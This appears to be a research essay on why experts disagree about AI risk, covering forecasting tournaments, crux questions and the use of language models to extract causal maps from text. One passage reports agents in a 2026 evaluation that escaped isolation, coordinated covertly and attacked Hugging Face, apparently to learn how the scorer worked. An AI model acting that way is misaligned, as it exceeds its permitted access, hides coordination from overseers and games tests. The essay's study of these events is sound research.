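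The skeptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. Both camps argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

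The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after the release of GPT-4. A journal article on the study, subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration" (Longterm Wiki, *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

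Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the camps had not understood each other, they expected different events by 2030, they expected different events in the longer run, or they had different worldviews.

They found moderate evidence against the first. At the end of the project, participants listed the best three arguments for each side, and the lists mostly matched. Both camps reported, for instance, that skeptics think extinction requires many steps and that killing everyone is hard. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned camp's beliefs left out that camp's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Each camp apparently treated its own expected outcome as the default and the other's as the end of a long and unlikely chain, a difference someone can miss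 even while summarizing an opponent's arguments quite well.

### How much an answer is worth

Most of the work concerned the second explanation. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The 2023 study was partly a search for such proxies. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions meant to take about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated how likely catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

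To rank the questions, they used the value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to another. In the report's example, a concerned participant puts catastrophe at 25%. She gives the crux a 20% chance of happening, and would put catastrophe at 6.2% if it did and 29.7% if it didn't. The two possible forecasts have to average out to her present one:

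0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged out to 20%, she would already expect to end up lower, and ought to lower her forecast today.

Her forecast would move by 7.5 percentage points on average, which sounds like a lot. But Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their published values correspond to a standard measure of uncertainty, in which the uncertainty about an event with probability p is

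H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. The value of information is a person's uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer. With logarithms to base 10, the concerned participant's uncertainty is 0.244 now. It would be 0.101 if the crux happened and 0.264 if it didn't, so the value of information is

0.244 − (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264) = 0.013

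Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.244 of the uncertainty. The crux, which represents what the median concerned participant could learn from her own best question, is worth about 5% of that. The median skeptic's best question was worth nearly 10% of knowing the outcome, although skeptics had much less uncertainty to begin with.

In each camp, the most valuable question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably assumed that their peers would have learned something important. That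 is reasonable, but a participant who gives this answer hasn't said what those peers would have learned, or what he thinks causes what.

Some popular topics had no value to the median member of either camp. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year through 2030 and whether the government would require developers to test AI systems before release.

### The best shared crux and the events of 2026

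Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question without coming closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which measures how much less two people expect to disagree once they know the answer. It is negative if they expect to disagree more.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers illustrate the crux's value with a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

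| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the gaps with and without the finding by their probabilities gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than the current gap. The report gives 21.48 points, a 5.35% reduction, apparently because it applies a percentage from the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. On either calculation, answering this question would be expected to close about a twentieth of the gap, even though it was one of the best that 22 people could find in eight weeks.

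There are good reasons why the answer to a single question wouldn't be expected to narrow the disagreement more. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a larger chance would already imply a probability above 0.1%. FRI also points out that if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Several answers together might do more, but nobody asked participants how they would react to combinations.

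The question of whether alignment researchers would become less worried was the worst for bringing people together. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if they did and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so the most probable result was a slightly wider gap between Riley and Claire.

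Even for Blake and Yael, the METR question narrows the gap only if evaluators find nothing, and events in 2026 have made that outcome harder to assume. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

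The break-in and covert coordination, though alarming, don't show that a model can copy itself, fund itself and survive attempts to shut it down, all of which the crux requires. METR judged that the attack served mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents after identifying them on July 20. A published conclusion that covers all three abilities is hard to find, so the question is best treated as open. In 2023, the median skeptic gave the crux a 1% chance of being met and would presumably give it a higher chance now.

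If the answer turns out to be yes, whether the disagreement grows or shrinks depends on how it is measured. Blake and Yael would be further apart in percentage points. But the median skeptic said she would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned median would stay at 25%, so the ratio between the medians would fall from 250 to 25.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the camps differed mainly about timing and were much closer on the longer run. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or push average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

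| Period in which one of these outcomes occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The forecasts for the 30th century deserve little weight. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on human forecasting covers events within two years, and many participants said such distant forecasts are very unreliable. Several skeptics considered their own numbers worryingly high, and their disagreement with the concerned camp was largely about speed.

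One question came close to the slow shifts of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Participants gave the year by which AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. Not all participants saw this change as bad. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned experts and 2450 among the skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

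The skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100, so most of those additional centuries must come from what happens after it exists. In their reasons and in follow-up calls, they said that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources, and that organizations might not deploy AI widely because of cost or a collective decision. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, while the concerned participants gave 4%. A researcher could add these claims about delegation to a causal map as factors that slow the move from capability to power, but nobody asked the participants to do so.

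The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as it did for large mammals on most continents. The concerned also put more trust in theoretical arguments that have several steps. *Why They Disagree* gives a similar explanation, based on podcast conversations.

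In the forum discussion of the study, one reader suggested that the preference for theory may come from the position being defended rather than from the people defending it. Anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument for it, while someone who expects continuity can point to history. Another reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. Both points seem right, and they suggest testing whether the same people also trust long theoretical arguments on subjects other than AI, which the study did not do.

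### A workshop that found no near-term dispute

In July 2025, CSET, the Georgetown research center that published Lohn's paper, hosted a two-day workshop with a similar aim. Attendees included Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, couldn't find any.

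Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also at the workshop, then drafted a joint essay from conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they felt it represented their views. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Until then, they expect industries to hand tasks to AI gradually, as confidence in its reliability grows. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived and people deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. All of them think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

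Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. The essay says it is "possible" that AI systems will match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Someone who gives this a 20% chance and someone who gives it a 90% chance could both agree with that sentence. FRI's study would have required them to state their probabilities.

The benchmark claim has held up well so far. The essay even names ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, according to the revised version of ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features designed by OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that benchmarks are a poor measure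 of real work has also gained some support. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

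The claim that adoption is gradual also looks right. McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

The shared claim most in doubt is that AI systems will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports new results, including a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI cautions that results without a computer-checkable proof could contain errors, and mathematics, unlike many other sciences, needs no laboratory. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on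 two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results. The claim may still be correct for most of science, but it no longer looks like a safe assumption.

The two sides' main dispute is over how fast AI can speed up its own development. In *AI 2027*, better AI automates more AI research, which produces better AI, and progress speeds up dramatically once the automation is complete. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would also require feedback from real-world use, which limits how fast this loop can run. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself this way.

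In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Its own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported the same month that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. So research is becoming more automated without an obvious acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if the loop has bottlenecks outside the laboratory, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues would expect it because the automation is far from complete. The essay's writers hope to develop measurements that would distinguish the two futures early, which this one can't yet do.

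Goals are easier still to agree on. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* describes an effort to find common ground in AGI debates that goes beyond definitions to real-world consequences. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful agency and a global security arrangement that keeps rival powers stable enough to build that way of living. Each depends on the other. Yuan (2026), in a Chinese summary with the same title, stresses that the United States and China share an interest in keeping their capacity for self-determination.

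Human agency is much more relevant to delegation and power than extinction is. But A and B would both endorse the goal and still disagree about whether training staff to check AI leads organizations to delegate less or more.

### An indicator is not a mechanism

The answers to the METR question show how little a conditional forecast reveals about the causal reasoning behind it. Xander, a concerned participant, would have raised his estimate of catastrophe by 10 points if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, because the finding would mean that powerful AI was coming sooner. Zoe, also in the concerned camp, would have become a bit less worried, because it would mean that evaluators were working well enough to catch the problem by 2030. Riley expected both effects and couldn't tell how they would balance. Averaging Xander's and Zoe's answers might make the finding seem unimportant to the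 concerned camp, even though it would move their forecasts in opposite directions.

The study's question on economic growth split participants in the same way. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. But when they assumed such growth, ten of the 22 participants gave a higher risk of catastrophe, eight gave a lower one and four gave the same. The concerned group split five to six. Stella thought such growth would show that people had found a way to control very capable AI. Hank, a skeptic, thought a world sharing the same AI-made technology might be more vulnerable to disruption. A causal map could include both accounts and show that they are compatible.

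A conditional forecast also mixes an event's effects with what the event reveals about the world. Suppose someone says catastrophe is more likely if the government passes strict AI rules. She may think the rules do harm. More likely, she thinks the rules would help, but that a government would pass them only if AI had become frightening. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants answered in the second way, and therefore draw few conclusions about whether participants considered an event good or bad in itself. Using such answers to assign the plus and minus signs in a causal map would be a mistake.

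A researcher who wants to know which direction participants expect the rules themselves to move the outcome can ask, "Suppose a court imposed these rules for reasons unrelated to AI's progress. Would your estimate go up or down?" Any difference between the answer and the original conditional forecast shows how much of that forecast reflected what the rules' adoption would reveal about AI's progress. Participants would also need to say which steps they think lead from the rules to the outcome, as they would in a mapping interview.

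### Writing a crux about lost skill

Loss of skill is harder to recognize than extinction because there is no clear moment when it happens, so a crux about it needs a main question with a threshold. One could ask, "In 2040, at most hospitals that use AI for diagnosis, will doctors miss more than half of the errors that auditors plant in its output?" Suppose A puts the probability at 52% and B puts it at 22%.

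The obvious crux is whether doctors lose skill in the near term: "By the end of 2030, will a large study find that doctors who have used AI daily for two years catch fewer planted errors than they did at the start?" Another possible crux concerns the link that A and B dispute: "By the end of 2030, will hospitals whose doctors do badly on such tests have cut back on AI more than hospitals whose doctors do well?" The two experts might answer like this.

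| Forecast | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch fewer errors by 2030 | 80% | 80% |
| Main outcome in 2040, if they do | 60% | 25% |
| Main outcome in 2040, if they don't | 20% | 10% |
| Hospitals with weak checking cut back | 20% | 80% |
| Main outcome in 2040, if they do | 12% | 12% |
| Main outcome in 2040, if they don't | 62% | 62% |

On the question about skill, A and B would be 35 points apart after a yes and 10 points apart after a no. The expected gap is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10, or 30 points, the same as today. Each would learn something, but on average they would come no closer, because they already agree that delegation erodes skill. The question about hospitals would close the gap completely, because A and B disagree only about whether hospitals cut back. Real experts would never match so neatly, but the example shows why it helps to draw the causal maps first and then write the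 cruxes from the disputed links.

The wording needs as much care as the choice of question. "Cut back" should refer to what doctors do, such as the share of scans they read before they see the AI's answer. A definition based on official policy would miss tired doctors who quietly rely on the system. The experts should also agree on what a "no" answer would mean, because skill may take longer than four years to fade.

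Even a yes would not prove B's mechanism, because hospitals with weak doctors might cut back for lack of money. Researchers could get better evidence by testing doctors at many hospitals and telling a randomly chosen half of the hospitals their results. If B is right that organizations delegate only what they can check, hospitals that learn of poor results should cut back more than equally weak hospitals that don't. If they carry on as before, A's view holds even when people notice the problem. If the informed hospitals cut back and the others don't, A is right about invisible mistakes, B is right about cautious organizations, and the direction of the link depends on whether anyone measures doctors' skill.

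Designing questions like these takes many hours of skilled help, judging by FRI's 35 moderated calls. AI systems may be able to do some of this work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, who also worked on FRI's study, used AI in a psychology dispute in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. For A and B, a system could propose question wordings or look for loopholes in them. But A and B should write down their own forecasts and reasons before the system suggests any, just as Morgan's interviewers waited before supplying information.

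## Extracting causal claims from text with language models

AI experts have given hundreds of long interviews and written far more than anyone could code into causal maps by hand. Language models can search all of it for causal claims at low cost, but they miss many links and sometimes give a link the wrong sign. A wrong sign would hide a dispute like the one between A and B, or make one appear where there is none.

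### From a sentence to a link

Suppose a hospital manager tells a public inquiry, "Once our doctors couldn't check the system anymore, we stopped relying on it." Software selects the passages about AI's effects, since most of a long transcript is about something else. A language model then records a causal link with its cause (ability to check AI), effect (delegation) and sign (plus). It merges this link with links from other passages that describe the same concepts in different words, and stores the manager's sentence beside it. A person then checks a sample of the links against the stored sentences.

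Without the stored sentence, the person checking would have to search the whole transcript again. Quotations are especially useful for catching wrong signs. Both halves of the manager's sentence describe something going down, so a model may enter a minus even though the link is positive. *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko) reports that models without detailed instructions often have trouble telling negative links from positive ones, and may add links that aren't in the text.

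Their own system works in three steps. The model first lists every noun and noun phrase in the text. It then keeps those that can rise or fall and are causally connected to others on the list. Finally, for each pair of remaining concepts, it looks for verbs that connect them, sets the link's weight according to the verb, and quotes the text as evidence.

Panda and colleagues used language models to extract causal claims from the essay about AI by Henry Kissinger and his colleagues. Given the same essay and instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15 concepts and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 20. The combined map has 24 concepts, so only 11 can have been on both lists. Human coders would also disagree about some sentences. Kissinger and his colleagues write that AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding", which could mean that AI reduces understanding or that it has no effect on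 it.

As a test, Panda and colleagues compared a model's map of a short passage with one made by a person. The maps had different numbers of concepts and links, but both ended in the same limit cycle. This is limited evidence that the maps agree, because the comparison covered only the four concepts in the person's map, and two maps can share a cycle without sharing all their links.

Running the extraction several times removes some errors. *Causal Claims in Economics* (Garg and Fetzer, 2026) applied GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, to 44,852 economics papers. The model summarized the first 30 pages of each paper three times and extracted links from each summary three times, which produced nine lists per paper. The main analysis uses only links that appear on at least four of them.

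Suppose that on each pass the model has a 60% chance of finding a particular genuine link and a 20% chance of inventing a particular false one. If the passes were independent, this rule would keep the genuine link 90% of the time and the false one 9% of the time. But real passes are not independent, because three lists share each summary and a model that misreads a sentence once will probably misread it again.

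Garg and Fetzer also recorded what evidence each paper gives for each link. The average share of links supported by methods designed to identify causes, such as randomized experiments, rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020. Similar labels would improve a causal map of AI's effects by showing the evidence for each link. But Garg and Fetzer left the direction of each effect out of their main analysis because papers report it in such different ways. If one paper found that better checking increases delegation and another found that it reduces delegation, both would count as the same link.

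### How much the models miss

To measure accuracy, researchers need texts that already have a correct causal map. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) used 292 academic papers that each contain one causal loop diagram. They removed the diagram, gave ten models the text and the number of concepts to look for, and asked them to reconstruct the diagram. The results below are for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5.

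| | Precision (share of its answers that were right) | Recall (share of the diagram it found) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 97% | 57% |
| Links | 85% | 31% |

Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.535 out of 1. Another language model graded the links, accepting any that either the diagram or the text supported and giving important links more weight when calculating recall. So most of what the model being tested wrote down was defensible, but it left out most of the diagram.

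Low recall is especially a problem for feedback loops, because missing one link turns a loop into a chain. If a model had an independent 31% chance of finding each link, it would find all three links in A's loop only about 3% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since an author who discusses one link in a loop often discusses the next. Even so, finding few loops in automatically extracted maps doesn't show that experts believe in few.

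Part of the shortfall arises because 12% of the concepts in the diagrams appear nowhere in the text. But the models also did poorly when given the concepts and asked only for the links. Their scores fell as more of the causal information was implicit, and experts leave a lot implicit when they talk to each other.

None of these models is newer than 2025, and later ones may do better. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) compares how well commercial cloud models and models that run on a researcher's own computer extract and discuss causal loop diagrams. Local models would be useful for expert interviews, since a researcher who has promised confidentiality may not be able to send transcripts to an outside company.

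It is also hard to say what makes one extracted map better than another. For *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*, Berijanian and colleagues compared several scores with people's rankings of extracted maps. Ordinary F1, which requires exact matches, had almost no relation to the human rankings, with a correlation of 0.016. The best alternative reached 0.415. It tolerates differences in wording and gives partial credit for a link that connects the right concepts but has the wrong sign:

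score = (2T + P) / (2T + P + F + M)

Here T is the number of correct links, P the number with the wrong sign, F the number of false links and M the number of missing ones. If we score A's map against B's, four links match and one has the opposite sign, which gives a perfect score of (8 + 1) / (8 + 1) = 1, even though the two maps' loops work in opposite ways. Anyone who extracts maps to study disagreement should report sign errors separately.

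People don't always agree on quality either. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) describes software that turns therapy transcripts into diagrams of a client's psychological processes. These transcripts are more like expert interviews than academic papers are. Raters liked the themes the software found but agreed poorly with one another on the more subjective measures of its performance.

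### Optimists and pessimists on a podcast

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, applies language models to arguments about AI on an unusually large scale. The September 2026 version covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, except two that were unavailable. The podcast's interviews typically last two to three hours, and these episodes came out between April 2018 and March 2026.

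Two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. An "integrator", GPT-4.1, compared their summaries with the transcript and wrote a final one. The three models divided the work in the same way at each later step. They extracted 1,943 conclusions from the summaries, usually with four to seven premises behind each, and sorted the premises into five types.

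| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Every technological revolution has destroyed some jobs and created others (Sam Altman) |
| Forecast | Something will happen | AI will make many jobs go away (Altman) |
| Causal | One thing changes another | Automation creates gaps in wealth and opportunity (Ray Dalio) |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable (Altman) |
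| Definitional | What a term covers | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood (Eugenia Kuyda) |

Only the causal premises, 28% of the total, could go directly onto a causal map as links. Factual premises are the most common, at 41%.

The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by other speakers on three topics: existential risk, employment and human relationships. They counted a pair as a disagreement if one person could not hold both conclusions. On existential risk, 82% of pairs were disagreements, compared with 37% on employment and 26% on relationships. Many optimists and pessimists on the last two topics are therefore talking about different things and could both be right.

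For each pair of speakers who disagreed, the models looked for divergences, or incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence is a "root" if it would remain after the speakers settled their other differences. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks of AI are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, have seven divergences, of which three are roots. One root is whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four other divergences depend on it, including whether developers can make AI safe by adding guardrails step by step.

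Because guests state so many facts, we would expect many factual disagreements even if premises conflicted at random. Koçak and colleagues therefore compare the roots with this random baseline. If three of the ten premises in a pair of arguments are causal, we would expect 30% of that pair's divergences to be causal. The table gives averages over all pairs with at least one divergence.

| Debate and type of root | Actual share | Expected share | Difference in points (95% interval) |
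|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Existential risk: forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Existential risk: factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Employment: forecast | 47.8% | 18.9% | +28.8 (18.4 to 40.2) |
| Employment: causal | 37.8% | 29.0% | +8.7 (0.4 to 17.3) |
| Relationships: causal | 42.3% | 24.0% | +18.3 (3.3 to 33.5) |
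| Relationships: evaluative | 29.6% | 25.6% | +4.0 (−8.8 to 17.2) |
| Relationships: definitional | 10.4% | 4.1% | +6.4 (−1.1 to 16.7) |

On existential risk and employment, the speakers disagree mostly about what will happen and what causes what. Koçak and colleagues also argue that values and definitions matter more in the debate on relationships. This is plausible. Kuyda cites figures on how users feel after talking to a chatbot, while Andrew Huberman, in a separate episode, objects that real human interaction is preferable, which no such figure could refute. But the last two intervals include zero, so values and definitions may cause no more disagreement in that debate than we would expect from how often the speakers bring them up.

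The intervals are wide because the 9,182 pairs on existential risk reuse only 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling conclusions instead of pairs, which made the interval for causal roots about six times as wide. They did not resample speakers, so the intervals may still be too narrow if several conclusions come from the same guest.

The way the models label divergences may also exaggerate the shortage of factual disagreement. The baseline works best if clashes involving a factual premise are labeled factual divergences, but a factual premise can also clash with a premise of another type. Paul Krugman's premise that robots are not going to take all our jobs counts as factual, while Kai-Fu Lee's premise that displacement will increase rapidly after five years counts as a forecast, and the models labeled the clash between them a forecast divergence. In the six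 comparisons that Koçak and colleagues publish in full, eight of the 15 roots have premises of different types. Four of those eight involve a factual premise, but only one of the four is labeled factual. The six comparisons were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common this is, but the researchers could check it across the whole data set.

### Competing accounts of jobs

For each topic, the models also grouped the arguments on each side by causal mechanism. The researchers then matched the two sides by hand under a few underlying questions. For employment, they found 25 optimistic and 13 pessimistic mechanisms, including these.

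| Question | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI replace workers? | AI takes over routine tasks, and people move to work that needs judgment (17 speakers) | AI agents and robots take the place of workers in many fields (4) |
| Will new jobs make up for lost ones? | Earlier technologies created new jobs, and AI will too (8) | AI goes deeper than earlier technologies and will destroy more jobs than it creates (2) |
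| Who gains? | Training and policy help displaced workers adapt (5) | Wealth and opportunity go to a few, and others fall further behind (6) |
| Is less work a good thing? | AI raises productivity and makes society better off (7) | People lose a sense of identity and purpose that income can't replace (4) |

The numbers measure how many guests made an argument, not how good it is. One entry, the argument from earlier technologies, is a reason for a forecast, not a mechanism. The models used the same arrow for reasons and causes, so a researcher would have to separate the two before drawing a causal map.

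Some of the opposing mechanisms are compatible. AI could move many people into better work while most of the new wealth goes to a few, and a causal map could show both as separate arrows from automation.

Delegation, skill and power come up often on the podcast, but Koçak and colleagues did not compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments on these topics. They counted 115 conclusions on dependency, loss of autonomy and deskilling, of which 39 were optimistic and 53 pessimistic. On the concentration of corporate and state power they counted 138, of which 25 were optimistic and 101 pessimistic. Matching each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one would give about 2,000 pairs on the first topic and 2,500 on the second, similar to the 2,400 on employment. The researchers have released their prompts and code. One guest describes people relying too heavily on AI, losing the knowledge that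 civilization needs, and being unable to recover it once nobody has a reason to learn. This mechanism is close to the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the models filed the guest's argument under existential risk.

### What the human check covered

Two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 randomly chosen summaries and then judged the language models' versions. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and had found arguments that the models missed. By June 2026, Koçak and colleagues had a new set of outputs. Both students accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same 30 summaries without reservation, and neither found anything invented.

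This is good evidence that the models can break a summary down into premises. But the students didn't compare the summaries with the transcripts, so they couldn't have noticed anything the models dropped or distorted while condensing hours of talk. They didn't check the divergences or the roots either, although the percentages for each debate depend on them. For those steps, Koçak and colleagues report only how often the models agreed. On existential risk, both workers found the same conflict in the same premises about 60% of the time, and both matched the final decision on whether a divergence was a root about 73% of the time.

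Even a reasonable difference between a student's reading of a text and the models' could affect a study of power. Andrew Ng thought that AI and the internet would increase inequality and concentrate power. One student listed this view as a separate conclusion, while the models listed it as a premise for another conclusion, that debates about aligning AGI are a distraction. The student didn't count this as an error. But the models assign topics to whole conclusions, so a researcher who searched for conclusions about power might miss Ng's claim.

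The models inferred about a third of the causal premises, which the speakers never stated, by assuming that each speaker's argument is coherent and adding the premises it needs. For example, Dalio says that automation creates wealth gaps and calls for a serious plan. The models added the premise that the harm won't go away without deliberate policy, and this became one side of a root divergence with Altman. Three of the four root divergences between them depend on premises that the models supplied for Dalio. He may well agree with all three, but a coder can't confirm that from a transcript.

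The guests are also not a sample of AI experts, since one host chose them and they include investors, economists and a neuroscientist. They spoke in public, some about products their own companies sell, and Koçak and colleagues do not claim that what the guests said matches their private reasoning. The interviews being compared can also be many years apart. Dalio appeared in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367, so Dalio might have argued differently if he had seen what Altman had.

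### Whether podcasts can replace arranged disputes

Koçak and colleagues write that their method gives observers "much of the same map of the debate" as adversarial collaboration. They compare their method with FRI's eight-week study of skeptics and concerned participants, which also found that disagreement about AI risk is not mainly moral.

The claim is fairly well supported for the list of arguments. FRI's skeptics expected the world to change slowly, and ten podcast guests saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. FRI's concerned participants argued that survival requires many things to go right, and one podcast guest made nearly the same point about complex systems. The podcast study also covers people who would not have agreed to eight weeks of debate.

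But FRI asked everyone the same questions, which is how it found that the two camps disagreed largely about timing. Podcast guests rarely give probabilities for the same outcomes by the same dates, so the software has no comparable forecasts to extract. It also can't show whether two speakers would still disagree after talking to each other, or what evidence would change either speaker's mind.

Agreement that the dispute is not mainly moral is a weak test, since two quite different maps could both show this. A better test would be to run the software on the forum posts from FRI's study and ask the participants whether the roots it finds are their real points of disagreement.

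### Simulated panels and AI interviewers

Some researchers use a language model in place of the experts. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer-reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash play five specialists discussing Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel chose 15 factors, such as policy or technology trends, and gave each one three possible states. It then scored, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another.

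That comes to 15 × 14 × 3 × 3, or 1,890 scores, each with a confidence rating. Few real experts would answer so many questions, which helps explain the appeal of simulation. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, and they kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that anyone can trace how a score was reached.

None of those words records what an energy expert believes. Agreement among the five characters doesn't amount to five independent opinions, because one model wrote all of them. Their confidence ratings don't show how far real specialists differ either. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related system that asks a language model for causal claims on many subjects and joins them into one large network. The claims may be sensible, but nobody can attribute them to particular people. Researchers could still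 use both approaches to prepare a study, for instance to suggest concepts to include or test whether a questionnaire makes sense, but they shouldn't count the outputs as expert opinions.

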